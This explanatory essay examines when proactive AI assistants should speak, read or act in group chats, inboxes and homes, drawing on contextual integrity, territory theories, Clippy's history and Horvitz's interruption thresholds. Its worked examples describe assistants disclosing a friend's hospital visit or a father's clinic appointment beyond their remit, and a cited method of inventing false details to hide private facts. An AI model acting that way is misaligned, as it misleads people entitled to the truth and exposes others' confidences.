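# When proactive AI assistants should stay out of group chats, shared documents and personal messages

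## What proactive assistants do, and which spaces people treat as theirs

A proactive assistant is an AI system that can speak or act without being asked at that moment. A reactive assistant answers only when somebody types a question, tags it in a channel or speaks its wake word. Most people first used language-model assistants reactively, alone in a chat window. Since 2025 companies have been putting assistants into places where people talk and work together, and some of these systems read everything posted there and decide whether to join in. An *intervention* is any unprompted message, edit, comment or emoji reaction from an assistant. *Restraint* is an assistant's choice not to intervene, read something or pass it on when it could.

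Researchers use the word "proactive" loosely. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) object that people often apply it to simple reminders and recommendations, which work quite differently from a system that anticipates a person's goals and acts on them. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) define the term more exactly in their survey *Proactive Service Agents*. They call an action proactive when the system itself introduces something that was not already in the current request or a preset rule. This can be a need nobody mentioned, a moment to speak, a question, or a commitment to do something in the outside world. The system must also have had a real alternative, such as silence, and have chosen based on its beliefs about the user's aims and the likely consequences. Its objective must include a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves a shared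 task. A timer doesn't qualify, even though it goes off without a new request, because its owner set the trigger beforehand. An agent that weighs whether to carry out a vague request or ask what it means can qualify.

Under this definition, whether an assistant is proactive depends on one user's instructions, which works less well in a group. Suppose one of six flatmates schedules a summary of their chat for every Friday evening. She sees it as automation, but the other five did not ask for it, so to them it is as uninvited as a message the software posts without being asked. The broader definition is therefore more useful for people who share a space.

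### Reading, speaking, changing, carrying out

Tang and colleagues sort what an agent can do at any moment into four modes: stay silent, ask, assist or act. A silent agent keeps observing, so an assistant that never posts in a family chat may be reading all of it. It therefore helps to separate four acts that people often confuse. *Reading* means taking in messages, files or sounds. *Speaking* means showing something to the people there. *Changing* means altering what they have made or arranged, such as a paragraph or a calendar entry. *Carrying out* means taking information from the space to another person or place.

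Suppose five friends share a chat, and Ana adds an assistant to find a date for dinner. Ben writes that he can't do Thursday because he has a hospital appointment. The assistant has to read that message to do its job, and when it posts that Friday suits everyone, it does what Ana added it to do. If it also posts "Good luck at the hospital, Ben", it is using the same message in the same chat, but Ben may well wish it hadn't. If it moves the dinner in all five calendars, friends who expected only a suggestion find their evenings rearranged. And if Ana later asks for help with an email to Ben's manager, and the draft says Ben will be in hospital on Thursday, the assistant has shared something outside the chat that Ben told only four friends. The friends didn't agree to any of this by agreeing to a search for dates. Permission to edit doesn't imply permission to read either, since the friends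 might gladly let software tidy their shared shopping list without wanting it to read their conversation.

Some builders already write parts of this separation into their systems. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one deployed agent's instruction file, which lets the agent read files and check calendars freely but requires it to ask before sending emails or public posts. The file also includes a reminder that access to the owner's things "doesn't mean you share their stuff". These rules separate reading from carrying out fairly clearly, but they treat reading as harmless because they are written from the owner's point of view. When the owner's files include other people's messages, those people may object even if the agent only reads them.

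An assistant can cause problems by speaking even when nobody minds it reading. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a meeting agent that listens, reads a document the group has uploaded, and talks. It can correct a participant in front of everyone, which the paper calls "a social cost distinct from any data concern". The agent announces itself, and people consent to its listening by joining the meeting. Speech has a separate hand-raise mode, in which the agent signals that it has something to contribute and the group decides each time whether to let it speak.

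For *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026), Borges built a personal agent called Liv, gave it an avatar and a phone number, and ran it for two months in WhatsApp and Signal groups with his friends. Twelve interviews followed with people who had met Liv there. One friend wanted more from the agent and complained that it had not reacted to a photo of her baby son. Nobody had explained to her that the photo was now in a memory store that belonged to one member of the group, and that she could neither configure nor inspect it. Borges and Gill conclude that consenting to an agent's presence is different from consenting to its processing of messages. Borges built the agent and studied his own friends, so the study can't show how common this misunderstanding is, but it does show that someone can welcome an assistant without knowing what it does with the things she shares.

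An assistant can't safely fill such gaps by guesswork. In Tang and colleagues' model, the agent updates its estimate of what the user wants after every reaction. It keeps a separate ledger of what the user has authorised, for which purposes and until when, and changes it only after a verified act of consent or withdrawal. If Ana's friends like the Friday suggestion, the agent has reason to think that they enjoy its help, but their reaction doesn't authorise it to access their calendars.

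### Five kinds of space

These permissions are complicated because few spaces have only one owner. The usual settings also differ in who belongs to them, who lets the assistant in and who bears the consequences when it oversteps.

| Space | Who belongs there | Who usually admits the assistant | Who bears the cost of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | One account holder, and in effect everyone who writes to them | The account holder | Correspondents, who may never learn of it; the holder, if a bad message goes out |
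| Family or friends' chat | A small circle bound by personal ties | Any one member | Everyone in the chat, and the absent people they talk about |
| Team channel | Colleagues, some with power over others | An administrator or team lead | Members, in front of their colleagues and managers |
| Shared document | Writers and reviewers, often with an unspoken owner for each passage | The document's owner or the employer | The person whose words the assistant alters or criticises |
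| Home | Residents, guests, and sometimes neighbours within range | Whoever buys and sets up the device | Anyone the device can hear or see |

A personal inbox holds many other people's messages, even though it seems like the most private of these spaces. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an agent built to imitate the paper's lead author from a personal message archive. Going through the archive meant rereading exchanges with former partners and confidences from close friends, some of whom had since died. Removing other people's names gives some protection, but it also limits what the system can usefully recall. The paper recommends that messaging platforms, rather than only the makers of AI assistants, provide the consent controls, since a platform can notify the other party, honour a refusal for a single conversation and cut off access later.

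Smart-home devices can also affect people who don't use them. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) adopts a division of these bystanders into visitors, residents, and uninvolved people such as neighbours and passers-by. Visitors who don't know the owner tend to feel uneasy, while family and friends worry less. Cobb and Bhagavatula (2021) found that people who owned no such devices often disliked the idea of having them in their own homes, yet were less concerned about devices in homes they entered for work. The recording may be much the same in both places, so discomfort may depend partly on whether people regard the room as theirs, although workers may also expect less privacy on the job.

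### One person decides, the others live with it

In most rows of that table, the assistant causes problems for other people as well as the person who admits it. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) distinguished "pilot" users, who introduce and configure smart home devices, from "passenger" users, who live with the result. From an online survey and hour-long interviews, they concluded that this arrangement is common in shared households and that the home ends up reflecting the pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their own lives. Research gathered in *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) also found that smart homes tend to reproduce a household's existing balance of power, for instance between parents and children.

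The same problem arises in workplaces, where it involves more data. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) examines an agent that people connect to their own channels and tools, and calls the result "asymmetric consent". When one employee links a shared Slack workspace, an email account or a team calendar, the agent can combine information about colleagues' comments, schedules and working relationships. It may do this entirely within that employee's formal permissions, in which case an access check would find no violation.

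The way developers build assistants is part of the cause. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one primary user but came to involve other people. It calls this design the single-user assumption. The standard format for feeding a conversation to a language model has one "user" role for human input, and training rewards replies that serve that user. When several people are present, such a system can mistake a bystander's words for the owner's or show one person's stored information to another. The paper also defines the *non-user*, someone who never operates the assistant but is affected by it because it holds information about them, senses the room they are in, or produces messages and actions that reach them. The friend who emailed Ana last year and the neighbour on the doorbell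 camera are both non-users.

### From the paperclip to the team channel

Disputes about uninvited help are older than language models. Microsoft shipped Office 97 with the Office Assistant, an animated character that most people remember as Clippy, the paperclip. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls in the Clippy chapter of *Hardcore Software* that people who got stuck in Word or Excel went down the hall to find the colleague who had mastered the program, so Microsoft set out to build that kind of help into the software. The hardest part to reproduce was a good human expert's ability to watch over your shoulder and know when to step in.

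A research group at Microsoft had been working since 1993 on how software could tell when people want help. *Lumiere Project* (Horvitz) describes prototypes that estimated, from a person's actions, what help they might need and how likely they were to want it at that moment. Horvitz (1999) also treated this problem as a matter of explicit decision rules. In the prototypes, a small window appeared only when the estimate passed a threshold that the user set with a slider, from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology. Office 97 used the group's statistical models to answer people who opened the Assistant themselves. The product team used a simpler set of rules for the unprompted tips, and the researchers feared from the start that these would distract people.

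When someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Office Assistant said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. People who accepted got a complicated series of options that they mostly left unused. Sinofsky calls this trigger "the mistake", but he doesn't accept that the researchers' method would have saved the feature. He thinks the artificial intelligence of the day was inadequate because Office had too many commands for a program to guess well what somebody wanted. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001, and Fortune (2016) later described it as "almost universally reviled". Some people did love it, and Sinofsky mentions in *More about learning from the past*, a 2005 Microsoft blog post, that their letters were still arriving.

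*Be Quiet?*, a 2003 paper by Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, tested whether the interruption or the poor advice was at fault. It had 49 students edit a document in an unfamiliar program. Some had a printed manual, some an assistant that answered questions, and some an assistant that also volunteered tips. A hidden experimenter supplied the assistant's words under strict rules, so the advice was competent. The tips made no significant difference to how long the work took, but students in both assistant groups felt strongly that the help was valuable. Competent interruptions, then, need not annoy people. However, these students were working alone on a set task, in a document they had little reason to care about or treat as theirs, and the experimenter had told them that unsolicited help might come.

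In *Intelligent Failures*, Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,148 memes about Clippy and found that much of the humour was about its lack of interpersonal intelligence, especially its habit of getting between the user and other people. Because the memes were made years later, they are weak evidence about office workers in 1997, but better evidence of what people had come to expect from assistants by the time the memes were made.

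By then, assistants had moved from personal screens into shared rooms. Smart speakers mostly wait for a wake word, but they can also act on their own once their owners connect them to lights and other devices. *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers* (2019) notes that a person may not know that the system acted, or why, and may be unable to step in. The participants felt fairly comfortable sharing their speakers with household members and visitors, though this reflects the views of the users, not of their visitors.

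The workplace and personal agents of 2025 and 2026 added language models that can follow the conversation itself. OpenAI piloted group chats in ChatGPT (Axios, *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*). Anthropic brought Claude into Slack channels with an optional "ambient" setting for unprompted updates (*Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied a proactive agent inside a large technology company. Zargham and colleagues note that users typically want little initiative at first and accept more as they get to know a system. In a group, however, familiarity varies, so the colleague who set up the agent may be ready for more initiative when a new member is seeing it post for the first time.

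Clippy interrupted one person at a time, had little information beyond that person's use of Office, and was easy for that person to turn off. An assistant in a group chat may have access to what several people have told one another, and a member who dislikes it may not be able to turn it off. People may still object to the content or timing of unprompted help, but they may also object to the information the assistant uses or to its joining in at all. Ben might have any of these complaints when he reads "Good luck at the hospital", and each calls for a different repair. Better models can improve the content, and better judgement of the moment can improve the timing. If people mind which information the assistant uses, a more capable model could make things worse, because it connects more of what it has read. If they mind the assistant joining in at all, improving the remark won't help much,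 because they want a say in whether the assistant is there.

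## Contextual integrity and theories of territory

*Contextual integrity* is the leading theory of what has gone wrong when people mind which information an assistant uses, as Ben might with his hospital appointment. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) because earlier theories of privacy dealt poorly with surveillance in public places, where any passer-by can see what the camera records. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life has separate spheres, each with its own principles of justice. Information can be shared properly within medicine, for example, yet sharing it at work may wrong somebody.

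### What a norm of information flow contains

The 2004 article describes two sorts of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine which facts people may reveal in a given setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates them with medical care, where a patient's physical condition is a proper subject and the patient's salary isn't. Norms of distribution govern where those facts may go afterwards. Nissenbaum gave norms a finer structure in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, from which the American university network Internet2 has collected extracts. In its current form the theory has five parameters:

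- The *subject* is the person whom the information is about.
- The *sender* is whoever passes it on.
- The *recipient* is whoever gets it.
- The *information type* is its topic, such as a diagnosis or a salary.
- The *transmission principle* is the condition under which it may pass.

Confidentiality is one transmission principle, under which the recipient may not share the information with others. Others in the book include reciprocity, need, consent and compulsion. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, insists that nobody can judge a flow until all five parameters have values. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, give the example of an insurance agent who asks an assistant to send a client's insurance details to a coworker on Slack. Whether that is appropriate depends on details missing from the request, such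 as the coworker's assignment.

Nissenbaum defines a context as a sphere of social life, such as healthcare or education, with its own roles, activities, purposes and norms. The purposes matter most, and she regrets not stressing them enough in her earlier work. She also warns readers not to think of contexts as places. A hospital is usually associated with healthcare, but two nurses discussing a film there are not engaged in healthcare. Similarly, a family's group chat isn't a context. The same people may use it to plan for an operation, choose a birthday present and gossip about a cousin, so the norms can change from one message to the next. Adding an assistant to the chat gives it access to all of these conversations.

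To judge a new practice, an analyst describes the flows it creates, identifies the context and compares each parameter with the existing norms. A change in any parameter counts as a *prima facie* violation, which creates a presumption against the practice. The analyst can still overturn that presumption after considering whom the practice harms, how it affects people's freedom and the balance of power, and whether it serves the purposes of the context better than the old practice did. For example, the 2010 book accepts that doctors may break strict confidentiality to report certain diseases to health officials, because the reports support the aims of healthcare.

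### A father's appointment, one parameter at a time

Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Nina use a group chat to plan the care of their father, Martin. He has asked them to share the driving to his hospital visits. Martin doesn't use email, so the eye clinic emails Ruth. She connects an assistant to her inbox and adds it to the chat. When Daniel suggests taking Martin to the coast on Tuesday, the assistant posts that Martin has an eye clinic appointment at ten that morning.

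In this family, the children who do the driving are allowed to know when and where to drive. The post fits that norm if we ignore, for now, that software sent it rather than Ruth. Each row below changes only one parameter.

| Parameter | What changes | Why the post is now inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The appointment is Ruth's own | It affects who can drive on Tuesday just as much, but Ruth's health is no part of planning her father's care |
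| Sender | The clinic's booking system tells Daniel and Nina directly | The clinic owes Martin confidentiality, and he named only Ruth as a contact |
| Recipient | The chat now includes a neighbour who looks after the garden | Martin expects his children to know about his eyes; the neighbour has no role in his medical care |
| Information type | The assistant adds the reason for the referral | A driver needs the time and place, and Martin may want to explain the rest himself |
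| Transmission principle | Martin told Ruth about this visit on condition that she kept it to herself | The post breaks his confidence |

A recipient's role can matter more than closeness. A paid carer who drives Martin to the clinic could properly receive the message, but the neighbour should not, despite being a friend of thirty years.

The information type can also change without the assistant reading anything new. Ruth's inbox might hold a note from the clinic, a query from Martin's car insurer and a receipt for a magnifying lamp. She could mention any one of these to her brother and sister. An assistant that combined them and announced that Martin was losing his sight would be passing on a different type of information. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern what somebody infers from them, and in Martin's case they clearly aren't.

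Nissenbaum's procedure creates a presumption against the original post, because Ruth would previously have told the others herself and no settled norm covers software that decides to do it for her. She is still the sender if the assistant is merely her instrument, but if it chose the moment and the words, it has some role of its own in the family's affairs, and nobody has agreed what that role is. The post gets Martin to the clinic and saves Daniel from booking a trip for nothing, but Ruth and Martin lose the choice of how and when to tell the others.

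The procedure can also be used to compare competing practices. The assistant could remind Ruth privately and leave the telling to her. This would serve the same purpose and depart less from the family's habits, so it is usually the better practice. The case for posting would be stronger if Ruth were on a long flight and Daniel were about to pay for train tickets.

### Reading as a flow of its own

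Information has already moved twice before the assistant posts anything. The clinic's letter has gone from Ruth's inbox to the assistant and the company that runs it, with Martin as the subject and Ruth's permission as the transmission principle. Daniel's and Nina's messages, which each of them used to send only to two siblings, now also go to the assistant and the company, and Ruth may be able to search the assistant's memory of them.

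Reading the letters isn't necessarily wrong. Under contextual integrity, an eavesdropper violates the privacy of the people talking only if the flow of information is inappropriate. But Ruth's click on "allow" doesn't make the flow appropriate. Nissenbaum rejects the view that notice and consent are enough to justify any practice, and Ruth, who consented, is not the person the letters are about.

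In her example of a street camera, the people being filmed can't see who is watching them. The camera's defenders point out that passers-by could always see these people, but these people could see the passers-by too. Daniel and Nina are in a similar position, since they can see what Ruth writes but not what her assistant has stored. The assistant's reading of their messages would be much easier to defend if they and Martin knew what it kept, and if it used the messages only to organise his care.

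One difficulty is whether software can be a recipient. In Nissenbaum's theory, recipients are people or organisations acting in social roles. The company that stores the messages fits this description, but a program that scans them for dates and discards the rest is harder to classify. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity for AI agents. An agent may work across many contexts from a single instruction, and it also helps shape the setting whose norms are supposed to govern it.

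### When no private fact moves

Late one evening Nina writes that she has found their late mother's recipe cards while clearing Martin's kitchen. Daniel replies with a story about their mother's terrible leek soup. The assistant posts three tips for preserving handwritten cards. The tips are accurate and could be useful, and everyone in the family has agreed to let the assistant read the chat. Nina puts down her phone and doesn't answer her brother.

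Contextual integrity hardly applies here, because the tips are about nobody, come from public knowledge, and reveal nothing to the three people who read them. This is a limit of the theory's scope, not a mistake in it. Nissenbaum (2007) offers it as a framework for evaluating flows of personal information and expressly not as a full definition of privacy. In the 2010 book, norms about information are likewise only some of the norms that govern each context. A defender of the theory could say that the assistant broke one of the other norms, perhaps one about leaving a brother and sister alone with a memory. That seems right, but explaining what such a norm protects requires a different theory.

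The sociologist Erving Goffman set out a theory of territory in "The Territories of the Self", a chapter of *Relations in Public* (1971). His territories are claims that people make and expect others to respect, such as claims to the space around their body, a place in a queue or personal belongings. The *information preserve* covers the facts about themselves that people expect to control when others are present, such as what they are thinking or what is in their letters. The *conversational preserve* is a person's claim to control who may draw them into talk, and when. It also includes the claim of people already talking to keep others from joining in or listening.

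The recipe tips intrude on this last preserve. Daniel and Nina had let the assistant listen to that exchange but not join it. The post also makes Ruth's phone buzz, which summons her to a conversation she had been leaving to the other two.

In Goffman's view, what matters is how much say the claimant has in what happens to the claim, and people do not always want their territories closed. If Nina had asked how to stop the cards fading, she would have welcomed the same three tips. The same reasoning applies to work in progress, such as the unfinished poster that an agent shared in the workplace study by Qadri, Denton and colleagues. People who plan to show a draft eventually may still object if somebody else decides when to share it.

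Goffman was writing about people who were physically together, so applying his ideas to a chat involves some guesswork. A posted message doesn't drown out anyone's voice, and a reader can scroll past it. But it stays between two messages that belonged together, long after people would have forgotten a spoken interruption.

### Whose space, and who makes the rules

How much an intrusion matters also depends on where it happens. In *The Environment and Social Behavior* (1975), the psychologist Irwin Altman classified territories by how central they are to people's lives and how long people control them. A *primary* territory, such as a home or bedroom, belongs to its occupants almost permanently, and an uninvited entry can feel like an attack on who they are. Almost anyone can temporarily use a *public* territory, such as a park bench. A *secondary* territory lies in between, such as a neighbourhood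 bar that the regulars feel is partly theirs, although they can't keep strangers out. Altman expected confusion and conflict in such places because outsiders may not recognise the regulars' claim.

Altman was describing physical places, but his classification carries over fairly well to digital ones. Private notes and a close family's chat resemble primary territory, and an open forum resembles public territory. A team channel looks secondary: the company owns it and an administrator can add an assistant to it, but the people who write there every day think of it as their own. If the comparison holds, an uninvited message should cause the most hurt in a family chat, while team channels should see the most argument about whether anyone is entitled to feel hurt. Members of one group may also classify the same chat differently. Ruth might see the family chat as a way to organise a driving rota,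 while Nina might see it as the closest the family still comes to spending time together at home.

Altman saw privacy as regulating contact in both directions, so people can suffer from too little company as well as too much. His theory therefore doesn't imply that an assistant should always stay silent.

Sandra Petronio, a communication scholar, explains in *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002) how a group arrives at its rules about information, which neither Goffman nor Altman covers in much detail. On her account, people regard private information as something they own, and someone who tells a secret makes the listener a co-owner with duties towards it. The co-owners then need rules about who else may know, how much those people may learn, and whether each co-owner may decide alone. Petronio calls it *boundary turbulence* when the rules are missing or somebody breaks them, and people often renegotiate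 afterwards.

In Petronio's theory, Martin and Ruth co-own the news about his eyes. When Ruth connected her inbox to an assistant, she treated that news as hers alone, probably without noticing. Nissenbaum would ask which norm of family care this breaks, while Petronio would ask what Martin and Ruth had agreed and how they might repair the agreement now. Petronio's question may be more practical for a family that has never discussed the subject. But both theories are about private information, so neither covers the recipe tips.

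People can also claim territory they have no right to. Suppose Ruth does most of the caring, regards the chat as her domain and gets angry whenever the assistant tells Daniel a date. Goffman and Altman can explain her anger, but that doesn't show that Daniel should be kept uninformed about his own father. That depends on what the arrangement is for and whether it is fair to Martin and Daniel. Nissenbaum's second stage of assessment is better suited to these questions because it covers harm, power and purpose.

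### Unsettled norms, unjust norms and plain disagreement

Much therefore depends on whether the second stage is reliable, and *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) surveys critics who doubt that it is. Birnhack, Prégent and Rule each argue that careful people may apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. New technology makes this worse because, where no norms exist yet, the analyst has to borrow them from a similar, older setting, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries. The choice of comparison largely determines the conclusion. An assistant in a family chat might resemble a secretary, a lodger or a calendar on the fridge. A secretary may read the post but doesn't join in family reminiscences, and a calendar may show appointments to anyone who walks into the kitchen.

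The theory's defenders can reply that it at least shows people what they disagree about. Ruth and Martin may never agree on the right comparison, but they can see that the sender has changed and discuss that. This is a good reply when people are using the theory to think through a problem together, but the theory is less help to a system that has to decide within seconds whether to post.

Existing norms may also be bad. The 2010 book concedes that the first stage of the theory is "inherently conservative", because it flags every departure from established practice. For example, some families discuss an old man's health among themselves and tell him last. If Martin's family did this, an assistant that learned the norm from their messages would also keep the information from him. McDonald and Forte, whom Diamantis also cites, argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the particular needs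 of vulnerable people, who may have had little part in making those norms.

Nissenbaum answers that established norms only create a presumption, which the second stage can overturn on grounds of autonomy or justice. Martin's own claim to be told first would count heavily at that stage. Diamantis thinks this flexibility makes the theory dangerous in court. A company that wants data has the resources to argue at length about social purposes and will reuse its arguments in later cases, while the individual opposing it appears only once. He therefore expects even neutral judges to favour companies over time. This is a prediction rather than a finding from decided cases, and he allows that every rival theory might do worse. The worry seems even stronger outside court, where the firm that builds an assistant may be the only party that carries out the assessment.

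Members of a group may also disagree about what is acceptable. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that contextual privacy isn't sufficient because acceptable disclosure can vary between users even in the same context. Nissenbaum and her followers answer that norms, unlike preferences, express a settled compromise among people's interests and serve a collective good, so neither Nina's discomfort nor Daniel's indifference is enough to show whether a norm was violated.

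This is persuasive for healthcare or voting, since whole societies have argued over those norms for generations. It is harder to apply to a chat among three siblings, which has hardly any settled norms beyond those they have worked out themselves. One firm objection may be enough to show that they haven't worked out this one. Petronio's account of co-owners making and repairing rules fits such small groups better. Expectations also differ between countries, so relatives who live in different countries may bring different norms to the same chat.

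### How language-model research has used the theory

Language model researchers have taken up contextual integrity enthusiastically. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) compared nine papers that apply it with four of the theory's basic commitments. Seven specified all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate information flow, as the theory does; the others measured such things as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of regulations. None based its verdicts on actual privacy norms, and none mentioned the theory's second stage, in which an analyst asks whether a norm is legitimate.

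The papers used laws or people's stated preferences in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to both. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Surveys can reveal people's preferences, but a patient might well prefer that a doctor not report an infectious disease, even though reporting it would be appropriate. One of the nine projects took its judgments of appropriateness from eight annotators.

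Later work shows the same tendency. *Need to Know* (2026) divides each text into spans that a task requires and sensitive spans that the task doesn't require. It assumes one recipient and one transmission principle throughout, and acknowledges that this simplifies the theory. *Got a Secret?* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for treating context as little more than a task's framing, such as emailing a boss or chatting with a friend. It found that agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models. More than three-quarters of the papers proposed a method meant for every kind of use, and all eleven publicly available tools it found were general-purpose too.

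A list of sensitive items would be both too strict and too lax for Martin's family. It would include "medical appointment", so the assistant would withhold the date of the eye clinic appointment from the people who have to drive there. It probably wouldn't include "lunch", so the assistant might mention that Martin is having lunch on Thursday with a woman his children have never heard of.

Measuring only what stays hidden can also reward false statements. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ways for an assistant to draft a reply without revealing its user's private information. Replacing the true detail with a plausible false one gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness, but the scoring doesn't account for whether the recipient was entitled to the truth. A false detail may suit someone who wants a day off for a job interview. But if Ruth's assistant told Daniel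 that Martin was busy on Tuesday because the plumber was coming, it would protect the medical fact and mislead a son who had promised to drive.

There is a reasonable case for the simpler methods, because a model that leaks less is an improvement even if the method captures only part of the theory. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) trained models on about 700 invented examples with lists of attributes to share and to withhold, and the models then disclosed less on a separate human-annotated test. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu agree that parts of the framework can be useful on their own, for instance to check legal compliance. They ask only that researchers not describe the result as privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

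The omitted parts seem to matter most in a group chat. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) asked six models, in seven configurations, to label the documents of an invented clinic. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86 per cent of the documents. They were much worse at listing who was allowed to see each one, and the weakest configuration matched the researchers' list for only 23 per cent. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so these scores partly measure agreement with one team's policy. But the access decisions also varied between runs. When each configuration labelled the same documents five times from an identical request, between 13 and 124 of its 2,520 decisions changed.

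Thornton and colleagues conclude that an accountable person should write the rules about recipients and that ordinary software, outside the model, should enforce them. A clinic can appoint someone to write the rules. In Martin's family, the obvious choice is Martin, but he isn't in the chat.

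## Weighing an interruption against silence

Even when a chat's norms are clear, an assistant has to decide whether a particular message is worth the interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a rule that researchers who build proactive assistants still start from. Applying it requires estimating how likely the user is to want help, and judging how bad it would be to interrupt when they don't want it or stay silent when they do.

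Horvitz tried the rule in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

Leaving questions aside for now, there are four possible outcomes:

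| | The user wants help | The user doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts | Welcome help | False alarm |
| The assistant stays silent | Miss | Welcome silence |

Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, but the decision depends on only two differences. C_false is how much worse a false alarm is than silence when the user doesn't want help. C_miss is how much worse a miss is than help when the user does. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected loss of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

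(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold for acting should be higher when someone is absorbed in another task, because a false alarm does more harm then, and lower when someone is in a hurry, because a miss does. LookOut's users could set the utilities or set the thresholds directly. Anyone who chooses a threshold of 0.25 implicitly treats one miss as being as bad as three false alarms.

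### From one person to six

Suppose Priya is working alone, an unwanted interruption does her 1 unit of harm, and help she wants does her 3 units of good. The assistant should speak if the probability that she wants help is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25, so it should sometimes speak even when she probably doesn't want help.

Now suppose Priya shares a chat with five flatmates and asks which day the council collects glass. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that a message in a group draws on several people's attention. If an unwanted message does 1 unit of harm to each of the six, C_false is 6. The answer still helps only Priya, so C_miss stays at 3, and the threshold rises to 6/9, or 0.67.

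Even this figure is lenient, because it assumes that the other five don't mind a message that Priya wants. If each of them loses 1 unit anyway, Priya gains 3 units from a welcome answer and the others lose 5 in total, so the assistant shouldn't post even if it is certain that she wants the answer. If they mind only slightly, at 0.2 units each, the net gain is 2 and the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. The threshold depends on how many people a message helps compared with how many it reaches, so it returns to 0.25 if the assistant messages Priya privately, or if all six want a public message, which raises C_miss to 18.

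The arithmetic also depends on three assumptions that each cause problems later: that a unit of annoyance means the same to everyone, that the flatmates' gains and losses can be added together, and that each message can be judged separately from the last one.

### Asking first

Horvitz's third option is to ask. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user does want help, asking is slower than providing it. Suppose asking reduces the benefit to Priya by half a unit whatever her answer. Compared with silence, asking gains 2.5 if she wants help and loses 0.5 if she doesn't, so it is better than silence when p exceeds 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Acting without asking is better still when p exceeds 0.5. The single threshold of 0.25 therefore becomes two, and the assistant should stay silent below 0.17, ask between 0.17 and 0.5, and act above 0.5.

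Asking in the group chat is less attractive because all six flatmates have to read the question. That interruption is a loss of 3 units, as much as the answer was worth to Priya, so the assistant should ask her privately or not at all.

An assistant should also ask a question only if the answer could change what it does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a model estimate how good its best choice would be after each possible answer, average these estimates, and subtract the value of its best choice now. The model asks only if the difference exceeds a penalty for asking. They tested this partly on a mixture of guessing games, in which naming an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. A rule based on confidence alone would treat 80 per cent certainty the same way in both games, although a wrong diagnosis forfeits ten times as many points. Across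 all their tasks, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Some questions are also more annoying than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question an attention penalty of 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if the agent could have found the answer itself. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order wastes their attention, while proposing a replacement that only they can approve may be worth it. Eight models handled customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting them to between one and three questions cut the attention penalty by 36 to 73 per cent, and they kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task reward they had earned without a limit. This suggests many of the questions were hardly worth asking. But these users had all requested something first, and people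 who haven't may be less patient.

### What waiting is worth

Horvitz's LookOut waited longer before offering help with long emails, because users wanted more time with them before they would accept an offer. But the basic threshold compares acting now with not acting at all. In a chat, the assistant can also wait and speak after the next message, but it can't take back a notification that six people have already seen.

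Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Priya wants its answer about the glass collection. This is above the group threshold of 0.67. Posting now has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 6, or 0.3 units.

The assistant could also wait for one more message. If Priya wants its help, there is a 90 per cent chance that the next message leaves her question open. If she doesn't, perhaps because a flatmate is about to answer, the chance is 20 per cent. The question stays open in 69 per cent of cases, and the probability that she wants an answer then rises to 91 per cent. In the other 31 per cent, it falls to 23 per cent and the assistant stays silent. Even if the delay reduces the value of the answer from 3 to 2.5, waiting is worth 0.63 × 2.5 − 0.06 × 6, or about 1.2 units, which is four times the value of posting at once.

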